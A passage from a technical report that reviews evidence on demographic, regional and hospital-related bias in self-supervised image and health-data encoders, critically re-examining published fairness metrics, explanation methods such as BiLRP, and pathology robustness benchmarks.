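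Studies may not be comparable even when they use the same rule to choose a layer. Brinkmann and colleagues also took embeddings from the layer that worked best in earlier probing studies. For the large version of iGPT, they report an effect size of 0.75 for the association between thin people and pleasantness, less than half of what Steed and Caliskan found. Neither paper explains the gap, which could come from the layer or from how each team prepared the images.

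The effect of depth also differs between architectures. Associations generally increased in number towards the end of the contrastive ResNets, apart from a cluster in the first layer that probably reflects brightness, but decreased in the transformers trained to match views. For the contrastive model NPID, Sirotkin and colleagues found that moving between the last two sets of embeddings changed ImageNet accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points but changed the summed strength of all associations by 9%. They suggest that engineers consider such differences when choosing a layer. This advice depends on the scores measuring bias accurately, and a layer could score better simply because it responds less to the brightness of the test pictures.

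A low score at one layer does not guarantee harmless output either. iGPT's final layer showed almost none of the human associations, but Steed and Caliskan still found sexualized output when they had the model complete artificial portraits cropped below the neck. Of the 40 completions for women's faces, 21 showed a bikini or a low-cut top. Of the 40 for men's faces, 3 were shirtless or wore a low-cut top, and 17 wore suits or other clothes associated with a career. The test used only five faces of each sex, but the difference is too large for the final layer's low scores to be reassuring.

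## Comparing released models across groups of people and regions

Researchers can also give a trained model a task and compare how often it is right for different groups. These accuracy rates are easier to interpret than the effect size from an association test, and the comparison can use thousands of photographs. But each photograph needs a group label and a correct answer, so somebody has to annotate the test set even if nobody annotated the training set.

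Researchers at Meta have published a series of these comparisons. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano et al., 2022) proposes three standard tests. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (Goyal, Duval et al., 2022) applies them to SEER, a family of SSL models that Meta trained on a billion randomly chosen public Instagram images. Meta therefore designed the tests and built the models that did best on them. The test photographs are public, so outsiders can repeat the measurements on any model they can obtain. Goyal, Duval and colleagues ask practitioners not to treat good scores as approval to use a model.

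### Three indicators

The first indicator is a search for similar faces. The queries are about 3,000 video frames from Casual Conversations, a set of videos of paid participants in five US cities who stated their age and gender. For each query, the researchers find the closest embeddings among the 24,108 faces in the UTK-Faces dataset. The *precision* is the share of retrieved faces that have the same gender as the person in the query. The search uses the embeddings without further training.

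The second indicator counts harmful labels given to people. A classifier labels the faces in Casual Conversations, and the indicator uses the five most probable labels for each face, ignoring any with a probability below 0.1. A label counts as harmful if it is "prison" or one of a list of animals, such as "gorilla" or "swine". "Face" and "people" count as human, and labels such as "beard" and "makeup" count as possibly human.

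The third indicator measures how well a model recognises everyday objects around the world. It uses Dollar Street, which contains 16,073 photographs from 289 households in 54 countries, along with each household's income. An answer counts as correct if the right label is among the model's five most probable. Because photographs from the same home look alike, the researchers average the scores within each household first, then across the households in a group.

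SSL encoders do not output labels, so they must be trained on labelled pictures before the second and third indicators can be measured. For the SEER paper, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned every model, including the supervised one, on the same labelled subset of the full ImageNet collection.

### Effects of labels and data on retrieval

The table shows the SEER paper's precision for the single closest face, in per cent. The first three models share an architecture with about 700 million parameters. All three SSL models use the clustering method SwAV.

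| Model | Training images | Women | Men | Gap | Darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | ImageNet | 67.5 | 91.8 | 24.3 | 58.2 |
| SSL | ImageNet | 62.1 | 93.0 | 30.9 | 50.3 |
| SSL (SEER) | 1 billion from Instagram | 86.7 | 96.1 | 9.4 | 78.2 |
| SSL (SEER, 10 billion parameters) | 1 billion from Instagram | 93.9 | 95.8 | 1.9 | 90.3 |

The first two rows come closest to isolating the effect of the training objective, because both models use the same images and architecture. The gap between men and women was 24 points for the supervised model and 31 for the SSL encoder. For darker-skinned women, the SSL encoder did hardly better than picking a face at random, which would match 48% of the time because women make up 48% of the faces in UTK-Faces.

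The indicators paper gives the opposite ranking. Goyal and colleagues counted the 10 or 50 closest faces instead of only the closest one, and found a gap of 25 points with labels and 20 without. They tested one model per setup, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Since the ranking reverses with the number of neighbours, the comparison is weak evidence about whether labels help or hurt.

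Both papers found a larger effect from the training images. With the same architecture and SSL method, replacing ImageNet with a billion Instagram images reduced the gap from 31 points to 9. Weak supervision gave a similar improvement. In the indicators paper, a network trained to predict the hashtags on 3.6 billion Instagram images had a gap of 11 points, less than half that of the supervised ImageNet model.

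Goyal and colleagues attribute SEER's results to the size of the network and the diversity of its training images, a sample of 10 million of which came from 192 countries. The indicators paper tests the role of diversity more directly by comparing SSL models trained on 1 million, 32 million and 1 billion Instagram images. With 1 million images, slightly fewer than in ImageNet, precision was about the same as with ImageNet. It rose sharply at 32 million and changed little between 32 million and 1 billion. Random samples from one source have roughly the same mix of people and places whatever their size, so if the training runs were otherwise comparable, the improvement came from the amount of data, and a more diverse source was not enough by itself.

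The small controlled experiments could not separate the effects of a group's share of the data and its absolute size. Here the shares stayed constant and the results improved, which suggests that absolute size matters. But the SEER paper estimates that women appear more often than men on Instagram, so the result may not apply to a group that makes up 0.1% of the images.

### Why a high retrieval score can be a concern

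Precision for the closest face is also the accuracy of a classifier that gives each query face the gender of its nearest neighbour. Goyal and colleagues chose a search partly because training classifiers for gender, age or skin tone raises ethical concerns. But anyone with a set of labelled faces can use the largest SEER model as a gender classifier, with an accuracy of 94% for women and 96% for men.

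The gap in precision between men and women can be small either because an encoder represents gender strongly for everyone or because it ignores gender. If it ignored gender completely, the closest face would be a woman's 48% of the time whoever was in the query, so precision would be 48% for women and 52% for men. Every model in the table except the largest has a wider gap than these 4 points, so the gap is hard to interpret without the two precisions.

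Whether an encoder should represent gender clearly depends on its use. Someone who searches for images with a photograph of a woman probably wants pictures of women. The SSL encoder trained on ImageNet returned a man for 38% of the women and a woman for 7% of the men, so it would work less well for women. When ranking job applicants from video interviews, a clear representation of gender is a risk because a later classifier can easily use it.

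The database also limits the test. UTK-Faces records apparent rather than self-reported gender, includes no non-binary people, and is unbalanced by skin tone. A shortage of darker-skinned women to match could lower precision for them, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because precision for darker-skinned men was above 92% in all four models.

### Harmful labels

On the second indicator, training on ImageNet without labels gave better results than training with them. In the SEER paper, the supervised model gave non-human labels to between 1.8% and 6.0% of the images in each gender and skin-tone group, with the highest rate for lighter-skinned women. The SSL model did so for 0.1% to 0.3%. It also gave human labels more often, to between 32% and 59% of each group compared with 18% to 37% for the supervised model, so lower confidence alone does not explain the difference.

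The same two models therefore rank differently on the first two indicators if retrieval counts only the closest face. The rankings can differ because the indicators measure different failures. An encoder may separate men from women well while the classifier built on it still gives "monkey" a probability above 0.1 for some faces.

The ranking also depends on the size of the network and on the test photographs. When Goyal and colleagues used the smaller ResNet-50, the supervised model gave fewer harmful labels and was among the best at labelling people as human. They also ran the test on about 43,500 pictures of people cropped from everyday photographs in OpenImages. The SSL model trained on ImageNet again gave the fewest harmful labels, but the models trained on Instagram were among those that gave the most, whether or not their training used hashtags. Training on Instagram therefore improved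 retrieval but gave worse results on this test than training on ImageNet.

Fine-tuning can matter as much as pretraining. Oquab and colleagues repeated the test on the largest SEER model but froze the encoder and trained only a linear classifier on top. SEER then gave a human label to 86.6% of the images of darker-skinned men, up from 57.2% in the SEER paper, where fine-tuning changed the whole network. The gap between darker-skinned women and darker-skinned men shrank from 36 points to 8. Both tests used the same pretrained encoder, so most of the original gap seems to come from fine-tuning.

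Beards may explain part of what remained. A classifier that gives "beard" a high probability has less probability left for "face", which can then fall below the 0.1 threshold. Oquab and colleagues note that their model, DINOv2, often gave men possibly-human labels because of the label "beard".

DINOv2 gave no non-human labels. It gave the label "prison" twice, both times when bars in the background looked like those of a cell. Oquab and colleagues found no clear pattern of bias against any group but acknowledge that a more thorough evaluation might find one. With rates this low, a single image can change the result for a small group. Casual Conversations has only 62 images of people aged 70 and over, so the smaller SEER model's rate of 3.2% non-human labels for them comes from two images.

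### Household income and region

Siméoni and colleagues ran the Dollar Street test on DINOv3 in 2025. The table combines their results with those of the earlier papers. Accuracy is in per cent, and the error ratio is the error rate for the poorest households divided by the rate for the richest.

| Model | Poorest | Richest | Gap | Error ratio | Africa | Europe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
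| Supervised, ImageNet | 48.3 | 77.9 | 29.6 | 2.3 | 54.2 | 76.2 | 22.0 |
| SEER, same architecture | 59.5 | 86.0 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 66.0 | 84.6 | 18.6 |
| SEER, 10 billion parameters | 59.7 | 86.6 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 65.9 | 85.6 | 19.7 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 90.5 | 23.1 | 3.4 | 74.0 | 89.7 | 15.7 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 90.9 | 21.3 | 3.3 | 76.7 | 90.7 | 14.0 |

DINOv3 has the highest accuracy in every column, but its accuracy is still 23% lower for the poorest households than for the richest. Siméoni and colleagues give the difference between Europe and Africa as over 14% for DINOv3 and over 17% for DINOv2, but the first figure is in percentage points and the second is relative. The relative difference fell from 17.5% for DINOv2 to 15.4% for DINOv3, and the absolute difference fell from 15.7 to 14.0 percentage points. The text of the DINOv2 paper gives larger gaps for DINOv2, 25.7% by region and 31.7% by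 income, which do not match the paper's table.

Whether the newer models are fairer depends on how one measures the gap. The difference in accuracy between rich and poor households has shrunk from 30 points to 21. But the supervised model made 2.3 times as many errors on the poorest households as on the richest, while DINOv3 makes 3.3 times as many, because errors fell for both groups but by a larger share for the richest. Goyal and colleagues emphasise that SEER improved accuracy by 23% for the poorest households and only 10% for the richest. The same results mean 22% fewer errors for the poorest and 37% fewer for the richest.

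The SEER paper's regional results do not include an SSL model trained on ImageNet, so they cannot separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. The indicators paper includes such a model, which recognised objects better than the supervised ImageNet model in every income group and region. It also did better than an SSL model trained on 1 million Instagram images, so Instagram's wider geographical range gave no advantage at that size. Among the Instagram models, the largest gain in object recognition came between 32 million and 1 billion images, while the largest gain in retrieval came at a smaller size.

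A model's accuracy on a region does not simply track that region's share of the pretraining data. Meta left images from the European Union out of SEER's training set to comply with data protection law, yet SEER did best on European households. This may be because European homes look like American ones, which are common in the Instagram data. The labelled ImageNet pictures used for fine-tuning may also contribute, since they come mostly from Western countries, so part of the gap between regions could arise after pretraining.

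DINOv2 also did better than SEER in every income group and region, with about a seventh as many training images, most of them from ImageNet or chosen for their resemblance to it. This counts against the idea that a model needs uncurated images from around the world to recognise objects in poorer homes. But the two models differ in pretext task, architecture and image selection, so comparing the finished models cannot show how much each difference contributed. DINOv2 may have done better because its training images suit a test whose labels come from ImageNet. A group's score also does not show which feature caused an error, such as an unfamiliar type of stove or, in medical images, a trace of the hospital that took the scan.

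Region and income are also correlated in Dollar Street. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) reports no low-income images from Europe, and only 280 high-income images out of 3,864 from Africa. Of the 63 African households, 37 are in the poorest group, with incomes of up to $90 a month, and only 3 are in the richest.

By a rough calculation, income could account for most of the regional gap. If DINOv3's accuracy depended only on income, the mix of incomes in each region would give 76.5% for Africa and 88.3% for Europe, a gap of 11.8 points compared with the actual 14.0. But 37 of the 62 poorest households are African, so the low score for poor households may reflect something about African homes. To separate the effects of income and region, researchers would need photographs from poor households in Europe and from many more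 rich ones in Africa.

### Health and behaviour data

Comparisons of released models rarely hold the training data fixed. In *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness* (2024), Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues kept it fixed by training their own supervised and self-supervised models on each of three datasets. MIMIC contains hospital measurements from 18,100 intensive-care patients and was used to predict who would die in hospital. MESA contains movement and light readings from 1,800 people and was used to tell sleep from waking. GLOBEM contains data on phone use, sleep and location and was used to detect depression.

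The study pretrained its SSL models with a version of SimCLR for time series, using rescaled and inverted signals as augmentations. The encoder was a small network with three convolutional layers, and the supervised models had a similar architecture. After pretraining, the study fine-tuned the SSL encoder on labels in six ways, from freezing all three layers to freezing none. It compared more than 100 models.

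To measure fairness, they divided a rate for a disadvantaged group by the same rate for an advantaged group and took the distance from 1:

$$\text{parity deviation} = \left|1 - \frac{\text{rate for the disadvantaged group}}{\text{rate for the advantaged group}}\right|.$$

If a model predicted death for 12% of one group and 15% of the other, the ratio would be 0.8, which deviates from 1 by 0.2, the most they count as fair. They calculated this deviation for the rate of positive predictions and for four error rates, such as the false negative rate.

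The best SSL variant kept only the middle layer frozen. Its average deviation was 0.21 on MIMIC and 0.17 on GLOBEM, compared with 0.24 and 0.23 for the supervised model. Yfantidou and colleagues describe the GLOBEM difference as a 30% improvement, though the rounded figures give 26%. They found no significant difference on MESA. The SSL model was slightly less accurate on all three datasets. On MIMIC, for example, its AUC was 0.829, compared with 0.839 for the supervised model.

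On MIMIC, SSL narrowed the gaps in AUC without improving predictions for the groups with the lowest AUC. The AUC for Black patients fell from 0.762 with supervised training to 0.759 with SSL, but the overall AUC fell by more, so the gap between the two shrank from 0.077 to 0.070. The same happened for patients insured through Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes.

The GLOBEM result has little practical importance because neither model could detect depression much better than chance. The AUC was 0.534 for the supervised model and 0.524 for the SSL model, and both confidence intervals include 0.5. For people with disabilities, the AUC was 0.613 for the supervised model and 0.323 for the SSL model. The confidence intervals for this group are wide and overlap, but the difference goes against the overall finding.

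The choice of layers to freeze strongly affected both accuracy and fairness. On MIMIC, the AUC of the six SSL variants ranged from 0.596 to 0.829, and parity deviation on MIMIC and GLOBEM was lowest at an intermediate amount of fine-tuning. The reported advantage therefore applies to one way of fine-tuning an SSL encoder, and engineers would need labelled data with group membership to find the equivalent for a new dataset. In a further test on MIMIC with 10 to 150 labelled examples per ethnic group, the two approaches had similar deviations up to 20 examples, and the SSL model had the smaller deviation from 40 examples on.

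Yfantidou and colleagues also compared how the two networks represented the same patients, using a similarity measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). The representations were more alike for the groups with the most accurate predictions, such as Hispanic and self-paying patients, than for Black patients and those on Medicaid. Yfantidou and colleagues suggest that the SSL encoder may capture patterns in Black and Medicaid patients that the supervised one misses. Group size could also explain the difference, because CKA tends to be higher in small samples and MIMIC has few Hispanic or self-paying patients.

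## Explanation studies: which features the models rely on, in the laboratory and in medicine

Explanation methods, unlike comparisons of groups, trace an output back to parts of the input or the network. They are especially useful when the output is correct, because accuracy then does not reveal any problem.

Researchers call a right answer for a wrong reason a *Clever Hans effect*, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small, unintended changes in his handler's posture and expression (*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*). Earlier work on the effect in machine learning, such as *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), mostly concerned supervised models. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised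 Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) looked for it in models trained without labels. The figures below come from the 2024 preprint, not the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

### Splitting a similarity into pairs of features

Explanation methods for classifiers usually explain the score of a class. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes that score back through the network, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution, until the whole score has been divided among the pixels. An SSL encoder has no class scores, so Kauffmann and colleagues instead explain the similarity of two images, measured as the dot product of their embeddings, $f(x)^\top f(x')$.

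Their method, BiLRP, divides this number among pairs of features, with one feature from each image. Suppose a pair of neurons $k$ and $k'$ has the share $R_{kk'}$. BiLRP passes it down to pairs in the layer below by the rule

$$R_{jj'}=\sum_{k,k'}\frac{z_{jk}\,z_{j'k'}}{\sum_{j,j'}z_{jk}\,z_{j'k'}}\,R_{kk'},$$

where $z_{jk}$ is the amount that neuron $j$ adds to the input of neuron $k$. The fractions for each upper pair add up to 1, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Tracking every pair would be slow, but there is a shortcut. One can run ordinary LRP on each coordinate $f_k$ of the embedding, separately for the two images, and multiply the results:

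$$\text{BiLRP}=\sum_k \text{LRP}(f_k(x))\otimes\text{LRP}(f_k(x')).$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that every pixel's share in the first image is multiplied by every pixel's share in the second. Kauffmann and colleagues then add up the pixels within each patch, drop the pairs close to zero, and draw the rest as lines between the two images.

For example, suppose two X-rays both have the embedding (4, 2), so their similarity is 16 + 4 = 20. In each image, LRP attributes 3 of the 4 units in the first coordinate to printed text and 1 to the lungs, and all of the second coordinate to the lungs. Pairs of text patches account for 3 × 3 = 9 of the similarity and pairs of lung patches for 1 + 4 = 5. The remaining 6 comes from pairs of a text patch and a lung patch.

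The calculation needs no labels, no later task and no record of where the images came from. But a person still has to look at the lines and recognise that printed text has nothing to do with lungs.

### Printed text on chest X-rays

Kauffmann and colleagues first tested PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. They merged two collections of X-rays to imitate the early pandemic, when X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce. One held 2,597 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all taken before the pandemic and therefore negative. The other, a public collection on GitHub, held 342 positive and 193 negative images.

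A linear classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's embeddings had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives) of 88.6% on 70 positive and 70 negative images. It correctly classified all 45 negative images from the NIH but misclassified 10 of the negatives from GitHub, a false positive rate of 40%. Because GitHub supplied only 25 negative images, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 21% to 61%.

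BiLRP showed that pairs of COVID-positive images were similar largely because of printed annotations. LRP showed that the classifier also used annotations as evidence against COVID-19, typically when they were in the upper right corner, as on the NIH images. The negative images from GitHub have different marks, which may be why the classifier so often classified them as positive. PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where the work was done.

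The merged training data could have caused much of the problem even if the encoder had no flaw. In the training set, none of the 2,552 NIH images was positive, compared with 272 of the 440 from GitHub. A classifier that labelled every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative would have been right 94% of the time. A classifier could use this shortcut with any encoder that represents the source of an image, and Kauffmann and colleagues did not repeat the X-ray test with another encoder.

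### Trucks with logos and people with fish

They did compare encoders on ordinary photographs. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish from ImageNet, using embeddings from four ResNet-50 encoders (CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and a supervised network). Barlow Twins matches views as SimCLR does, but prevents collapse by keeping the coordinates of the embedding uncorrelated. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

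| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks, logo added | Fish | Fish, with people | Fish, without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

For two images of garbage trucks, BiLRP attributed much of the similarity in CLIP to a printed logo in the lower left corner. To test whether the logo affected classification, Kauffmann and colleagues pasted a similar one onto every test image. CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 points, and 55% of its errors were then other kinds of trucks misclassified as garbage trucks. For the other encoders, that share was below 15%.

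They then removed the ten filters in an early layer of CLIP that responded most strongly to text. Afterwards, accuracy was 85.0% both with and without the logo, so the repair did no harm on this task. Removing twenty filters, however, lowered both figures to 81.2%. This is the most convincing result in the paper, because changing the picture and changing the network both confirmed the explanation.

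The evidence on fish is weaker. Anglers often hold their catch up to the camera. In all three encoders trained without class labels, BiLRP traced the similarity between such pictures to the people, mainly to the face in CLIP and to the body in SimCLR and Barlow Twins. The encoders hardly responded to the fish, which looks like the feature suppression described in the theory section. A person in the middle of the frame appears in most random crops, so recognising the person is often enough to match crops of the same picture.

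To measure the effect, Kauffmann and colleagues selected the test images with people and reweighted them so that each kind of fish counted as at most ten images. SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and Barlow Twins' from 83.1% to 75.6%, while the supervised network's fell by only 2 percentage points. But every encoder also did worse on the images without people than on the full set. Without reweighting, accuracy on the full set would have to lie between the accuracies on its two parts, so some of the drop comes from the changed mix of species.

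Only Barlow Twins did clearly worse on images with people than on images without them. SimCLR scored almost the same on both, but the kind of errors it made suggests that it was also affected. In more than 70% of their errors on images with people, SimCLR and Barlow Twins predicted one of the six species most often photographed with people, compared with 55% for the supervised network.

### Is the learning method or the data to blame?

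Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these effects come more from the learning method than from the data. The difference between CLIP and SimCLR is poor evidence for this, because the two models also learned from different data. CLIP and PubMedCLIP were trained on images with captions. Text in an image often reappears in its caption, so encoding that text helps a model match the image to the caption. The captions could therefore have caused the reliance on text.

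SimCLR, Barlow Twins and the supervised network allow a better comparison because all three learned from ImageNet. The supervised network's similarities came mostly from the fish, while those of SimCLR and Barlow Twins came mostly from the people, so the objective determined which feature was easy to use. Even so, an encoder that represents people would not harm a fish classifier if people appeared equally often with every species, but in these photographs they appeared more often with some species than with others.

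The clearest support for the claim comes from a much simpler method, an anomaly detector that Kauffmann and colleagues built for factory products. It learns only from pictures of intact items and flags a new picture if its pixels are far from those of its nearest neighbours in the training set. They tested it on five kinds of product, such as bottles and pills. Using an extension of LRP, they found that fine, grainy detail in irrelevant parts of the picture contributed to its anomaly scores.

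They then switched to a better resizing method that smooths out such detail. The scores fell for all pictures, and the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Blurring every picture before training and testing raised the F1 score to 0.93.

Changing only the formula for distance, with the same training pictures, also changed how far the F1 score fell. It fell by 0.19 when the formula added up absolute differences between pixels, by 0.12 with squared differences, and by 0.08 with fourth powers, which give more weight to a few large differences. The method clearly matters here, but the detector has no pretext task and learns no representation, so the result cannot be carried over to SSL encoders without a similar experiment on them.

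### What heat maps leave open

An explanation such as BiLRP's shows which pixels make two images similar to the encoder, but not which property of those pixels mattered. If the lines connect an angler in one image to an angler in the other, the encoder may be responding to human bodies, outdoor clothing or the pose. Each explanation also covers only one pair of images, and the selected examples that Kauffmann and colleagues published cannot show how common a pattern is across a dataset.

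A heat map also cannot show whether a later classifier will use a feature, or whether the feature came from the data or the objective. Testing this requires an intervention, such as pasting in the logo or retraining on different pictures. Even a clean heat map doesn't rule out spurious features, because some have no specific location. In medicine, one of the most important is the colour of a dye that covers the whole image.

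### The hospital in the tissue slide

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue stained with dyes. Laboratories cut, stain and scan the tissue slightly differently, which leaves a signature on the images. Two crops of the same slide share this signature, so according to the theory, an encoder that matches crops will tend to keep it unless the augmentations hide it. Because the signature covers the whole slide, researchers look for it using records of where each slide came from rather than heat maps.

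De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten released pathology encoders on 2,000 small tissue patches from five institutions, covering five types of cancer. A linear classifier trained on the embeddings identified the institution with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the type of cancer with only 69% to 83%.

They also proposed a *robustness index*. For each patch, they took the 50 nearest neighbours and counted how many showed the same cancer and how many came from the same institution. The index is the first total divided by the second. Only one encoder, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Even an encoder that arranged the patches at random would score about 1, because two random patches in this dataset share a cancer type as often as they share an institution (21% of the time).

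To link the signature to errors, de Jong and colleagues looked at breast and colon patches that a nearest-neighbour classifier had assigned to the wrong cancer. If institutions played no role, a fifth of the neighbours that led to these errors would come from the patch's own institution. For the encoder Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours did.

Later work confirmed the pattern on more data. BIFOLD describes PathoROB, a benchmark published in June 2026 with about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. Across 20 encoders, the hospital could be identified with 88% to 98% accuracy, and none was fully robust. In one example, a classifier confidently called a clearly malignant patch normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier had associated with healthy tissue. The encoders that did best were large ones trained on diverse data and ones trained with text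 reports. (The company Aignostics, which helped to build the benchmark, also develops pathology encoders.)

PathoROB uses a revised robustness index that ignores some neighbours. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) found a flaw in this index: on one PathoROB dataset, only 10% to 46% of the patches contributed to the score, and which ones did depended on the encoder. Their own measure covers every patch. It compares the patch's distance to the nearest patches with the same diagnosis from other hospitals against its distance to the nearest patches with a different diagnosis from the same hospital. Across 20 encoders, the hospital mattered at least as much as the diagnosis for 9% to 99% of patches.

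The study's control, DINOv2, was trained on ordinary photographs, yet it identified the hospital with 91% balanced accuracy and scored better on the study's measure than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders. An encoder can therefore represent a hospital's signature without training on a skewed collection of slides. Pathology training made tumours easier to recognise, but it left the hospital at least as easy to recognise in all 20 cases.

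In this report's terms, keeping the signature is mainly objective-induced bias, while a link between hospital and diagnosis is dataset bias. These studies compare pathology encoders only with each other, not with a supervised network trained on the same slides, so they cannot show whether labels would have prevented the problem.

### Effects on diagnosis

Recognising a slide's origin does harm only if it changes the medical result. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) tested seven encoders on grading prostate cancer, where a difference of one grade can decide whether a patient is treated or only monitored. Accuracy was 72% to 80% when the training and test patches came from the same slide, and 20 to 27 percentage points lower when the test patches came from a new slide.

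All nine slides came from the same hospital, so differences between hospitals cannot explain the gap. The embeddings also identified the individual slide with 81% to 90% accuracy, compared with 11% by chance. Some of this accuracy reflects real biology, because patches from one tumour resemble each other. HistoEncoder was best at both identifying slides and grading new ones, so a strong slide signature does not by itself mean poor grading. Nine patients are too few to rank the encoders reliably.

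*HERO* (2026) points out that existing evaluations measure robustness on small patches, although medical predictions usually concern a whole slide. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) tested whole slides in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*. They used eight encoders to train models that predict survival in colorectal cancer, then applied these models to 2,875 patients with two slides each. A British laboratory had prepared and scanned one slide from each patient, and a Norwegian laboratory had stained the other and scanned it on five machines.

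A model should predict the same outcome for every version of a patient's tissue. With the encoder Hibou-L, two versions received the same prediction only about 75% of the time. The figure was 82% for Phikon-v2 and between 85% and 91% for the other six encoders. A little of the disagreement may be legitimate, because the two slides were different sections of the tumour. But a linear classifier could also tell the five scanners apart with at least 98.6% accuracy, even on a dataset it had not trained on.

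Henriksen and colleagues reduced the problem without changing the encoders. They trained the prediction models on the same tissue scanned by different machines and penalised differences between the predictions for each scan. Agreement across scanners rose above 93% for six of the eight encoders. On a second task, predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the method raised agreement from 80% to 97% and the AUC from 0.63 to 0.73 when Virchow2 was the encoder. Virchow2 must have already captured useful biological information that ordinary training of the prediction model had not used. The method requires scans of the same tissue from several machines, and the best penalty strength differed between encoders and tasks.

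### Gender and age in CLIP's attention heads

Explanations can also point to parts of the network instead of parts of the image. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of CLIP with 384 *attention heads*, small units that each combine information from different patches. The final embedding is a sum that includes one contribution from each head, so researchers can examine the heads separately.

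The model assigned 25,416 photographs to 42 professions. It misclassified 78% of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39% of the male doctors. To find the attention heads responsible, Yasser and colleagues averaged each head's contribution over the photographs of a profession and compared the result with CLIP's text embeddings for the profession and for words such as "man" and "woman". They flagged heads that were strongly associated with one gender, then replaced each flagged head's contribution with its average over all photographs, which removes any information the head adds about a particular photograph.

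The measure of bias was Cramér's V, which is 0 if predictions are unrelated to gender and 1 if the relation is as strong as possible. Neutralising four heads lowered V by 5%, from 0.381 to 0.362, and raised accuracy from 64.3% to 64.7%. Neutralising four random heads from the same layers left V at 0.381 on average.

The effect was much larger for doctors. The share of female doctors recognised as doctors rose from 13% to 30%, mostly because of a single head in the last layer. But accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points, because the same head had helped the model recognise them. Yasser and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to diagnose bias rather than fix it.

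Even as a diagnosis, it needs a stricter test. They tried 2,400 combinations of thresholds for flagging heads and kept the one that reduced V the most on the same photographs they used for the final result. The random heads were not selected this way. A fairer control would search random sets of heads just as thoroughly and evaluate both choices on new photographs.

For age, neutralising three heads only reduced V from 0.224 to 0.222, and it slightly worsened the bias for security guards, the profession with the largest age gap. The model may spread information about age over many heads, or the method may be bad at finding it. Finding a head that carries gender also doesn't show where the model learned to link women with nursing. This CLIP model was trained on about two billion captioned web images, and the link could have come from the captions, the pictures or both.

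## Whether bias in the representation reaches the final decision

A skewed embedding leads to worse decisions only if somebody builds on it, for example by training a classifier to screen job applicants. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) calls the idea that stereotypes in a pretrained model carry over into such tasks after fine-tuning the *bias transfer hypothesis*. A weaker version holds that the pretrained model determines most of the later harm. If the hypothesis is right, repairing one pretrained model would help everyone who uses it; otherwise, engineers have to check each task's own data.

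*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that most of the evidence comes from language models. Several of the image experiments used encoders pretrained with labels. These experiments are still relevant because engineers freeze or fine-tune SSL encoders in the same ways, but the amount of bias that carries over may differ with the type of pretraining.

### What the encoder allows

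Let $Z$ be the embedding of a person's data, $G$ the person's group and $h$ a classifier trained on a frozen encoder. The classifier receives only $Z$, so the gap between its rates of positive decisions for groups $a$ and $b$ has a ceiling:

$$\big|P(h(Z)=1\mid G=a)-P(h(Z)=1\mid G=b)\big|\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}\big(P(Z\mid a),P(Z\mid b)\big).$$

The right side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two groups' probabilities of landing in any one region of the embedding space. It is 0 if the groups' embeddings have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. The inequality holds because the embeddings that the classifier labels "yes" form one such region, and the gap for that region can't exceed the largest gap.

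When an encoder separates two groups cleanly, the gap between their rates can therefore be anything from 0 to 1, and its size depends on the classifier's own training data. In the mediation analysis by Maity and colleagues, for instance, only about 8% of the added confusion between automobiles and trucks passed through the embedding. An encoder that makes the groups indistinguishable makes their rates equal, but it can still cause unequal errors if the groups differ in what the classifier is meant to predict.

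The ceiling no longer applies when engineers retrain the whole network. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a linear classifier to explain why a bias can survive even then. Suppose the classifier has weights $w_{\text{src}}$ after pretraining, and gradient descent adapts it to a small target dataset $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The gradient for each example is a multiple of that example, so the final weights are

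$$w = w_{\text{src}} + \sum_i a_i x_i$$

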